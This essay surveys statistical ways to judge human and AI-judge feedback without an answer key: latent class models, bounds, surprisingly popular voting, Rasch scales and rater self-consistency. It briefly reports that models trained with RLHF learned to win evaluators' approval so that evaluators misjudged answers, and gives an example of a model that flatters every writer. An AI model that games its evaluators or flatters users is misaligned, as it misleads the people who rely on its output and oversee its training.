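A small example shows how agreement alone can reveal accuracy, and what it leaves open. Raters A, B and C answer yes/no questions, and half of the true answers are yes. Each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and their errors are conditionally independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q, they agree at the rate

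pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

It is easier to work with each rater's advantage over guessing, d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin and 1 for a perfect rater. Twice the agreement rate minus 1 then equals the product of the two raters' advantages. Suppose A and B agree on 74 percent of the questions, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. Then

d(A) × d(B) = 0.48

d(A) × d(C) = 0.32

d(B) × d(C) = 0.24

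Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the last gives d(A)² = 0.64. If d(A) is 0.8, then d(B) is 0.6 and d(C) is 0.4, so the raters' accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 percent. We found these without knowing the answer to any question. This takes at least three raters, because two would give only one equation for two unknowns.

Once we know the accuracies, we can weight the votes. If A says yes while B and C say no, the probability of yes is (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7), or 49 percent. A majority vote would have recorded a no, even though the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

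But d(A) could also be −0.8. The accuracies would then be 10, 20 and 30 percent, and every probable yes would be a probable no. Both sets of accuracies produce exactly the same agreement rates, so more data can't show which set is correct. Statisticians call this label swapping. We choose 90, 80 and 70 percent only because we assume that the raters beat chance. It's enough to assume this of one rater, since every pair agrees more than half the time and so all three must be on the same side of 50 percent.

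Software has to include this assumption somewhere. Pullin and colleagues use a default prior that expects raters to be right about 60 percent of the time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) requires a rater's false acceptance and false rejection rates to sum to less than 1, which means the rater accepts true items more often than false ones, although one of the two rates can still exceed one half.

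It is safe to assume that people beat chance when they label photographs of dogs, but less safe when they judge answers from a model that has learned to win their approval. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators were wrong about 58.5 percent of the time after RLHF. If three such evaluators made independent and symmetric errors, truth inference under the assumption that they beat chance would estimate that each was right 58.5 percent of the time, and it would tend to label the wrong answers as correct. Items with known labels remove the ambiguity, as Zhang and Martinez prove for their own model, but those labels have to come from outside the crowd.

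### How a shared bias becomes the truth

The assumption of conditional independence can fail in a way that is more damaging than label swapping, because the raters may agree about something other than the correct answer. In an invented example, seven raters mark answers as correct or incorrect. Half of the answers are correct and half have a confident tone, and tone has nothing to do with correctness. Five of the raters go by tone, marking confident answers correct and hesitant ones incorrect 90 percent of the time. The other two check the facts and are right 90 percent of the time. In the long run, the raters agree at these rates:

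| Pair of raters | Number of pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow tone | 10 | 82% |
| Both check facts | 1 | 82% |
| One of each | 10 | 50% |

The Dawid–Skene model has a single latent class to explain these numbers. Tone explains the agreement in ten pairs of annotators and factual correctness explains it in only one, so the best fit is tone. The model therefore estimates that the five annotators who follow tone are about 90 percent accurate and the two who check facts are about 50 percent accurate, the same as chance.

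The resulting labels match tone on about 99 percent of the answers and the facts on 50 percent. A simple majority of all seven raters would have matched the facts on about 53 percent, because the fact-checkers occasionally tip a close vote. Estimating each rater's reliability makes the consensus slightly less accurate here, since it takes away the fact-checkers' votes.

A careful researcher could notice a problem. If tone alone explained the agreement among raters, the two fact-checkers would agree with each other only half the time, but they agree on 82 percent of the answers. Walter and Irwig note that with four or more raters, a goodness-of-fit test can sometimes detect such a mismatch, though it may have low power. But even a decisive test couldn't show which group was checking facts, because five people who checked facts and two who followed tone would produce the same table.

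Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a more general result for panels of AI judges. In their simplified model, each judge's score is a weighted sum of an answer's quality and a nuisance attribute such as its style. The two are independent and follow the same bell curve. One can therefore mix them into two new variables that explain the scores equally well, just as one can rotate the axes of a graph without moving the points. This makes it impossible to tell from the scores which variable is quality, even with unlimited data.

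Zhao, Shin and colleagues' method in *CARE* (2026) looks for several shared influences on the judges' scores and, in its basic form, treats the strongest as quality. That rule would pick tone in the seven-rater example. They suggest alternatives for when the strongest influence may not be quality, including using a small set of answers that humans have rated.

Shin and Sala instead rewrite some of the answers, changing features such as length or formatting while trying to keep the content the same. They then reduce the influence of the features that shift the judges' scores. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, their method agreed with the reference labels 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the better version of CARE and 51.7 percent for a majority vote. But CARE was slightly more accurate on a dataset of online comments. Shin and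 Sala's method no longer relies on consensus alone, because someone has to decide that length and formatting shouldn't count, and a labeled validation set helps to choose the rewrites.

Raters can share subtler influences than a preference for tone. Those with the same training can misread the same borderline cases, and AI judges often share errors too. Zhang and Martinez asked seven AI models the same yes/no questions ten times each, and compared the results of a latent class model with human labels. When the latent class model assumed conditional independence, it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of AI model, prompt and dataset. A model with this assumption treats agreement as a sign of accuracy even when raters share errors, so it tends to be overconfident where a warning would be most useful.

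For these reasons, the latent class is better described as whatever best explains the raters' agreement than as the truth. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) is similarly cautious about a related model of AI judges, describing the fitted quantity as the panel's underlying consensus "rather than a correctness oracle". A rater with a low score departs from that consensus but may not be biased relative to the facts.

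### What the answers show without independence

If conditional independence is doubtful, we might drop the assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that the raters' answers then establish nothing about the share of items that are truly positive. If a panel labels a thousand replies as toxic or harmless, the true share of toxic replies could be anything from 0 to 1, however many raters there are and however strongly they agree.

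The proof takes one line. Let θ be the true share of toxic replies and p(u) the share of replies that receive a particular pattern of answers u, such as "toxic, toxic, harmless". Let q₁(u) be the frequency of that pattern among the toxic replies and q₀(u) its frequency among the harmless ones. Then

p(u) = (1 − θ) q₀(u) + θ q₁(u)

We observe only p. If q₀ and q₁ both equal p, the right-hand side becomes (1 − θ) p(u) + θ p(u), which is p(u) for every θ, so every θ fits the data perfectly.

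In this scenario, the raters' answers have nothing to do with toxicity. This is true of the five tone-followers in the example above, who agree with each other on 82 percent of the answers but know nothing about the facts. Assuming that toxic replies receive at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two could still be equal. Chen and colleagues apply a fact about mixtures, already known by their own account, to panels of AI models, whose errors are likely to depend on one another because the models share training data and methods.

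Dawid and Skene's model avoids the result by assuming conditional independence, so that assumption, together with the one about beating chance, turns agreement into evidence of truth. Chen and colleagues replace it with outside calibration. Suppose we know from other data that a rater flags at least a share a of the toxic replies (its sensitivity) and passes at least a share b of the harmless ones (its specificity). If the rater flags a share w of all replies, then

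(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1 if they fall outside that range. The upper limit holds because the flagged replies include at least aθ that are truly toxic, so w cannot be smaller than aθ. For the lower limit, the rater can flag at most all of the toxic replies and a share 1 − b of the harmless ones. So w is at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b), which rearranges to the formula.

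Chen and colleagues apply the bounds to 1,000 replies for which experts had also agreed on labels. GPT-4 flagged 56.2 percent of the replies, with a sensitivity of 79.5 percent and a specificity of 87.1 percent. The upper limit is 0.562 / 0.795, or 70.7 percent, and the lower limit is (0.562 + 0.871 − 1) / 0.871, or 49.7 percent. The experts' figure, 65.0 percent, lies between them. Allowing for sampling error in the sensitivity and specificity widens the range to between 46.8 and 74.4 percent.

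The range is wide because the method treats 79.5 and 87.1 percent as minimums. If we knew these rates were exact, we could solve for θ and get 65.0 percent. That match doesn't independently confirm the method, because the rates came from the same 1,000 replies and expert labels. The calibration holds for new replies only if the rater makes errors at similar rates, which may not be true if those replies are longer or more persuasive.

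Two other AI models labeled the same replies, but adding their calibrated answers did not narrow the range. The three models tended to miss the same toxic replies. All three missed the same 14.2 percent, compared with the 4.5 percent or so expected if their errors had been independent. The calibration relies on expert labels, so anyone who uses these bounds is again using experts as the reference, at least for a sample.

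### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Another way to get more out of a crowd without an answer key is to ask its members an additional question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted, even when a majority gave a different answer.

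Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes", because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. Those who say "no" probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree, but people who say "no" expect to be in the minority, because they can see why others would get it wrong. The average prediction for the share of "yes" votes is therefore very high. The actual share is lower, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

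Prelec and colleagues give a numerical example. Suppose two thirds of people will say yes if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 20 out of 21 will if it is. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows for certain which situation they are in. Each person combines their own hunch with the shared background evidence, so those who lean toward yes predict that 6/7 of people will say yes, and those who lean toward no predict 5/7. The average prediction is about 81 percent. The actual share is 67 percent, lower than predicted, so the method's answer is no.

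They contrast this with a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the numerical version, two thirds of people again say yes, with the same confidence as before. But on average they predict that only about 42 percent of people will say yes, so yes is surprisingly popular and the majority answer stands. The votes and confidence levels are the same in both cases but the correct answers differ, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions make it possible to tell the two cases apart.

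The method works only if the crowd's average prediction falls between the vote share expected when the answer is correct and the share expected when it is wrong. In a large crowd with the same mix of five tone-followers to two fact-checkers, about 90 percent will mark a confident answer as correct if it is correct, and about 67 percent will if it is wrong. If the crowd predicts 80 percent on average, the method gives the right verdict in both cases. If everyone overestimates how much others trust a confident tone and the average prediction is 95 percent, the method will reject confident answers that are correct. If the average prediction is 60 percent, it will never overrule the majority.

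Someone in the crowd must also know the right answer, or at least have evidence for it. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for idealized respondents in a large sample, the method selects the best answer given the available evidence. If that evidence is incomplete or misleading, that answer can still be wrong. They also warn that on controversial topics people may submit dishonest predictions to help the answer they favor.

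In tests by its developers, the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote over 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The improvement was largest for state capitals, at 48 percent. It was only 14 percent for general knowledge, the one study with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Those workers predicted a fairly even split on most questions, so the method could do little to change the result. In human feedback, likewise, asking annotators to predict how others will answer adds little if they cannot guess.

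The artworks are closer to the problem of a shared bias. Most people assume that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, which is sensible for one person because expensive works are rare. But when a panel votes, that assumption is counted once for every member. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, while the panel's majority vote had only a 10 percent chance. The surprisingly popular method in effect accepted a high price once about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

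The idea has not carried over easily to AI models as voters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested a version that estimated the expected votes from correlations between the models' answers instead of asking the models for predictions, and found that it did no better than a majority vote. This suggests that such an estimate is a poor substitute for a person who knows why others will be fooled, but it doesn't show that asking the models would fail.

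Surprising popularity is also much easier to interpret when there is a fact to discover. If annotators choose between two poems and the quieter one gets more votes than they predicted, we learn that a taste for quiet poems is more common than they thought. We would need a further argument to conclude that the quieter poem is better, or that those who preferred the other one were biased.

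## A shared measurement scale as the reference

Truth inference treats each label as one of a few categories. Many annotators give scores instead, and a 3 from a strict rater may express the same opinion as a 4 from a lenient one. Schools have long had this problem with essay markers. Psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological measurement, estimates how strict each rater is and corrects for it. The reference is then a common scale on which answers, questions and raters all have a position.

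The best argument for this reference is fairness. If two answers go to different raters, the one with the more lenient raters has an advantage unrelated to its quality. A common scale removes that advantage without requiring an answer key or assuming that the majority is right about any particular answer.

### What goes into a score

When an annotator gives an answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, the score reflects the answer, the question the annotator was asked, the annotator's standards, and chance. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) call separating such influences a major challenge in fields from medical diagnosis to grant review.

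The oldest approach splits each observed score into a "true score" and a random error. The true score is the average we would get if we could repeat the same measurement many times. It can still be inaccurate, because it includes any error that recurs in every measurement, such as the extra point an annotator always gives to long answers.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. The low intraclass correlations for the psychiatrists were estimates of reliability. Validity, by contrast, is whether the scores measure what we want them to. Counting the words in an answer is almost perfectly reliable, since everyone who counts gets the same number, but the count is not a valid measure of helpfulness.

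A common scale also needs measurement invariance, meaning that the questions work the same way for different groups of raters. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Their scores would then be on three different scales with the same label, and the average would be hard to interpret.

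### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual way to build a common scale is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model of school tests by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to ratings of hateful comments. For each pair of neighboring answers on a rating scale, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher one:

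log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

- P(k) is the probability that the rater chooses category k, and P(k − 1) the probability of the category just below it.
- θ is the position of the comment, which is higher for more hateful comments.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. "Does this comment call for mass killing?" has a higher difficulty than "Is this comment disrespectful?", because a comment must be more hateful to earn a high score on it.
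- α is the severity of the rater, or how much evidence the rater needs before giving a higher score. Severe raters call fewer comments hateful.
- τ(k) is the threshold for category k, the extra step from one answer to the next.

All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds. If a yes/no question has δ and τ both at 0 and a comment has θ at 1, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 73 percent probability of saying yes. The probability rises to 88 percent at a severity of −1 and falls to 50 percent at +1. The model attributes these differences to the raters, so the comment's θ stays at 1 whoever rates it.

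To estimate all this, the raters have to score some of the same comments. If one rater saw only comments that nobody else rated, low scores could come from either a severe rater or a mild batch of comments.

Mignemi and colleagues point out that the formula also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater is equally severe with everyone they rate. Nor does it account for the order of rating, although a mediocre essay may well look better after a terrible one. Mignemi and colleagues add terms for each of these effects. Followers of Rasch, as Sachdeva and Boudol explain, instead keep the model fixed and treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept. The more flexible model will describe the ratings better, but adding a term also means deciding to correct for a departure from the simpler model rather than treat it as a flaw in the instrument.

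### Strict compared with whom

If we add 5 to the position of every comment and to the severity of every rater, θ − α stays the same, and so does every probability in the model. We therefore can't tell the two versions apart, however much data we collect. As with Bradley–Terry scores, only differences are meaningful, so someone has to choose where zero is.

A common solution is to set the average severity of the panel to zero. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of news summaries. This works well within one panel, but it makes a rater's severity depend on who else is on the panel. Suppose three raters have severities of −1, 0 and +1, with +1 the strictest. If the strictest rater joins two others whose severities on the same scale are 1.5 and 2, the new panel's mean is 1.5. Setting that mean to zero changes the rater's severity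 from +1 to −0.5, which makes them the most lenient on the new panel even though their scores haven't changed.

An outside anchor can prevent this. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. The researchers fixed both ends of the scale with examples, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and one about trafficking children for 100. But they told raters to place everything in between according to their own values, so two people could agree about both ends and still differ by 40 points in the middle.

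The model also cannot detect a bias that all raters share, such as a preference for longer responses. Tests of measurement invariance have a similar limitation, because they identify questions on which a group departs from its own pattern on the other questions. If a group is stricter by the same amount on every question, the model assigns its members a higher severity, even if they are stricter because they understand all the questions differently.

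### One instrument, two scales

Sachdeva and Boudol show how much depends on who sets the scale. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated about 50,000 social media comments by answering ten questions about each one. The questions start with the comment's sentiment and respectfulness, move on to insult, dehumanization, and calls for violence and genocide, and end with whether the comment is hate speech. Nine AI models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

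The researchers first built a separate scale from the models' answers. The comments fell in much the same order on it as on the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Many evaluators would stop there and conclude that the models can replace the people.

The gaps between the milder questions, such as those about respect and insult, were similar on the human and model scales. But the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further up the models' scale, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models would say yes. Models answering more uniformly than people would not alone explain this difference. The formula has no term for consistency, so uniform answers could stretch the scale, but they would have widened the gaps between the milder questions too.

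To draw the two scales side by side, Sachdeva and Boudol had to choose how to align them. They shifted the human scale until the sentiment question had the same difficulty on both. If they had matched the genocide question instead, the scales would have agreed at the severe end, and the models would have seemed too quick to call comments disrespectful. The gaps between questions on each scale would not have changed. Whether we call the models strict about what counts as genocidal or lax about what counts as disrespectful depends on which question we assume means the same to humans and models.

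They then put the models on the human scale, fixing the comments and questions at their human values. All nine models were less severe than the median person, which means they were quicker to see signs of hate. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from the same company, −0.76. This difference of 0.58 logits doesn't depend on where the zero is set, and it means the odds of GPT-OSS choosing the higher of two neighboring categories are about 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4. But reversing the order of the questions made GPT-OSS stricter by about 0.6 logits, roughly the gap between the two models.

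A single severity value also hides differences between questions that go in opposite directions. Relative to their own overall severity, all nine models answered yes too often to the general question about hate speech, and mostly not often enough to the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88 percent of both people and models labeled it a call for violence. Three quarters of the people also labeled it a call for genocide, but only one of the nine models did.

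The models are biased here on the human scale. But the question is whether the comment "calls for the deliberate killing of a large group of people", and a comment can call for violence without calling for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally. If the reference were the question's wording, the people might instead have been too quick to say yes. The human scale can't settle this because it is made from the answers that are in doubt.

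Agreement between the models did not guarantee a working scale either. The thresholds τ(k) should rise from one category to the next, so that "strongly agree" takes a more hateful comment than "agree". If two neighboring thresholds are in the wrong order, the category between them is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment, and no longer marks a distinct step. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds had no overall order. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can agree on whether a comment calls for violence while using the intermediate answers haphazardly or hardly at all. People had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the creators of the corpus had already reduced its five answers to two.

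Cong and colleagues found another difference that a correlation of scores can hide. They fitted the Rasch model separately to ratings of 1,600 summaries by eight people and by 17 small open models. The rank correlation of estimated quality between the three human experts and the seven larger models was 0.688. They then measured how far the ratings of each summary lay from the Rasch model's predictions, as a sign of how hard the summary was to judge. The correlation between the two groups on this measure was only 0.092, which suggests that people and models struggle with different summaries. Some of the drop must be due to noise, however, because each quality estimate rests on twelve expert ratings (three experts scoring four aspects), while each measure of difficulty rests on three.

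### Does everyone belong on one scale?

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, object to a common scale for safety ratings. They argue that if people from different cultures perceive harm differently, a model with one scale will record the differences as misfit or error. They prefer to measure how well each group's scores track a chosen reference, without assuming that the groups share a scale. For example, images that a group scored 3 out of 4 for harm should be labelled unsafe in the reference more often than images it scored 2.

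Mishra and colleagues tried this with two references on the same ratings of AI-generated images. When the reference was a set of trained raters who followed written guidelines, the groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst. When the reference was the rest of the crowd, the groups of Black raters did worst. So which groups seemed to use the scale badly depended on the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalized groups that the crowd tended to overlook. They also warn against using their measure to exclude anyone.

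The objection is strong against a company that fits one scale and discards the raters who don't match it. It is weaker against the Rasch model itself, because Sachdeva and Boudol found most of the differences they report by looking at what didn't fit the model. Mishra and colleagues also rely on a common dimension. In their theory, each image has a single true severity, which every rater perceives in their own way, and the chosen reference stands in for that true severity.

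### A rater's own consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose comparing each rater with themselves, whereas all these methods compare raters with one another. They argue that if someone gives the same answer 90 points on Monday and 15 on Thursday, we should ask whether there was a preference to measure at all. Self-consistency is an attractive reference because it needs no answer key or majority and doesn't penalize unusual views.

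The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps out of politeness. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as misreading the task. They count an answer as a genuine preference only if it is none of these three.

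Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM, for pairs of near-duplicate items that the same person had rated. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people in 75 countries talk with AI models and rate each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

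Not all of these are clear cases of inconsistency. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater may have seen a difference between the replies that mattered. The paper also states that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20 percent overall. An appendix gives a similar rate, 55 percent, for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, or about 31 per rater. PRISM asked each person for six conversations and showed up to four models' replies to each opening prompt, which makes up to 36 pairs of replies per person. The larger pool therefore probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt, which raters were asked to tell apart.

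The firmest evidence is the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs by hand:

| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
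| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections are not good people | 63, 85 |

Since the search kept only pairs that differed by 15 points or more, we can't use the table to estimate how often people are inconsistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One person can also appear more than once. For example, the three scores for the greeting make three pairs, the widest 90 points apart.

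Some of the repeat ratings may not have been made on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. Several of the published examples come from later in a conversation, such as a reply to someone's thanks for advice. If the two replies were on the screen together, a large difference between their scores is weak evidence about whether opinions last. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, so some raters may have left one slider in the middle.

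### How the coding shapes the result

All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues take this strong association as evidence that their categories capture something real, but it was close to guaranteed, because they had defined a non-attitude largely by content that gives no plausible basis for a preference and used the type of content to decide. For example, the same 50-point swing counted as a non-attitude when the reply accepted someone's thanks, and as a constructed preference when the reply offered cookbook advice to someone who had asked for a story.

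In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the test used seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. On the pairs judged equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

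That rater is hard to defend. But the average scores for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, while the averages for the other two equivalent pairs were almost the same. Either the change of wording moved the average by about 15 points, or many raters saw a difference in substance that the researcher did not. The first prompt was about rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, the second about maximizing power output. Similarly, the researcher expected a question about self-injury to seem less harmful if the person asking said they wanted to avoid the risks, but a rater might reasonably take that remark as a sign that the person was in danger. In both cases, the researcher's opinion of what the prompts mean is the reference for judging whether a rater is consistent.

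The paper's most quoted results are that consistent raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm, and that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. For both results, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or harm to children, rather than across repeated or near-duplicate prompts. They divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from everything that person had rated. A low ratio counted as consistent.

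But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote them at many levels of harm. A rater who ignored those differences and gave every prompt in a theme a 90 would have a ratio of 0, the best possible.

The top of the scale can also make a rater look consistent. In an invented example, rater B sees every prompt exactly as rater A does but scores it 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100:

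| | Scores in one theme | Scores on other prompts | Mean in the theme | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 60 | 0.38 |
| Rater B | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 88 | 0.29 |

B seems more consistent only because the scale ends at 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score, and conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. A ceiling would also produce a negative correlation. The floor at 0 likewise makes people who see little harm anywhere look more consistent, so the net effect depends on where most scores lie. The 13 points may still include a real difference between careful and careless raters, but this measure can't isolate it.

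The 18.6 percent also seems too high. To get it, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels from the full group, panels from only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Panels from only the less consistent half changed it on another 11. The two counts together make 18.7 percent, so the published figure appears to combine them. Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts, on which a modest change of panel can easily change the majority. Since verdicts also changed with the less consistent half, they are sensitive to who is asked, whichever half one keeps.

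### Why consistency cannot show correctness

An annotator who always chooses the longer answer, or always takes "helpful" to mean "polite", will pass every repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and call consistency necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating.

Calling consistency "necessary" is too strong if we plan to average the ratings, because averaging removes much of the scatter in a person's repeated scores. Selecting raters for consistency also reduces this noise, but it may increase the bias if the most consistent people follow a simple rule such as "longer is better". An inconsistent rater can also be right some of the time. For example, one person gave both 47 and 1 to the same reply, which merely repeated the prompt, and the 1 was surely right.

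One objection Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that better noise models could handle inconsistent raters, for instance by giving each annotator their own error rate. They reply that the remedy depends on the cause of the inconsistency, since one should discard a non-attitude but repair a confusing question. This reply is convincing but limited. They add that ordinary noise models work poorly when errors lean toward permissiveness, but this claim relies on the 13-point result.

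Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. The reply is that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content and the wording. But attention can also vary with content, since most of us would read a reply about slavery more carefully than a reply to "Hello".

They also make a good case that such checks are affordable. Repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 20 other items between a rating and its repeat, and 15 to 20 repeats per person. Such a test would avoid most of the problems with the PRISM and PluriHarms data, because people would rate identical items on separate occasions. One objection is that the problem may be rare in practice, and another is that training may come to rely less on human preferences. They reply that both are open questions. They have not tested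 whether removing inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model.

The hardest objection concerns weak preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, we could call the other 25 percent mistakes, or we could record that the person slightly prefers A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that the second reading is often right when people are weighing real considerations. They reject it when people have no preference at all, or when the choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. But a list of scores doesn't show which of these applies. The person who gave the neutral reply about Kanye West an 87 and later a 54 may have valued its balance the first time and resented its evasiveness the second, and we have no more reason to treat one score as the real preference than the other.

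## What people would prefer on reflection as the reference

One possible reference is idealized preference, meaning what a person would prefer with better information, more reflection or fewer reasoning errors. It is appealing because the person who gave the feedback may be able to correct it. For example, the person who scored a neutral reply about Kanye West 87 and later 54 may be able to tell us which score they stand by. By this standard, feedback is mistaken if the person who gave it would withdraw it under those conditions, and biased if the corrections tend to go in one direction.

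Suppose a writer shows an AI model the first chapter of a novel and gets two replies. One calls the chapter brilliant, and the other points out that nothing happens until page nine. The writer prefers the first, but a week later learns that the model calls every chapter brilliant and wishes they had taken the second. We can call the first choice a mistake without putting anyone else's taste above the writer's, because the writer now rejects it too. A hundred annotators who agree can be wrong in the same way, since they might all change their minds on seeing an error they had missed.

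In the 100-prompt example, annotators would take back 60 of their 70 choices of the long answer. If they stand by all their other choices, the bias is +60 points, compared with +70 when the reference is an answer key. The two references differ on the 10 pairs in which annotators would still prefer the long answer if they knew about the error, perhaps because the error is trivial and the explanation is good.

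This calculation assumes we know what the annotators would do with more information and thought. Someone has to decide how much of each they should have, and philosophers have been arguing about that for decades.

### From desires to informed desires

Philosophers debate what makes something good for a person. On the simplest desire-based theory, something is good for me if I desire it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the obvious counterexample of someone who desires a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. We could reply that something is good for me if I would desire it after learning all the relevant facts. But facts are little use if I can't understand them or have no idea what the options would be like for me. In the version Shemmer arrives at, I know about every life available to me, can understand what I know, have experienced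 all of those lives, and am good at choosing means to my ends.

Much of this debate starts from Richard Brandt's 1979 book, which proposed a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with the relevant facts, and the desire is rational if it survives. For example, a writer who wants a model to call their chapter brilliant would have to repeatedly picture the model giving the same compliment to every other chapter it reads.

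A person who had been through all this might want very different things. Shemmer imagines a labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self would like to spend the afternoon on a hard mathematical problem, but that doesn't make doing so good for the labourer. Peter Railton's 1986 theory avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On this theory, something is good for the labourer if the informed self, considering the labourer's actual situation, would want the labourer to want it.

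*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers a similar standard for AI, under which a model does what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed. This standard would avoid many errors that come from acting on people's observed choices, which can reflect ignorance, addiction or low expectations. But developers would have to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens" to those choices, and they can't work out the corrections from the choices themselves. Gabriel also points out that a rational and informed person may still want to hurt someone, and concludes that AI needs further limits on what it may do.

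### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati made a related objection a year later. In Shemmer's summary, both argue that a fully informed adviser would have to know how events feel to people living very different lives, but nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once.

Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article of the same name, contrasts choosing between lives with choosing an ice cream. Someone who tries liquorice and then peach keeps the same tastes, but someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly oblivious to them is choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could appreciate both lives from the inside would need such a changeable personality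 that they might have no preferences of their own.

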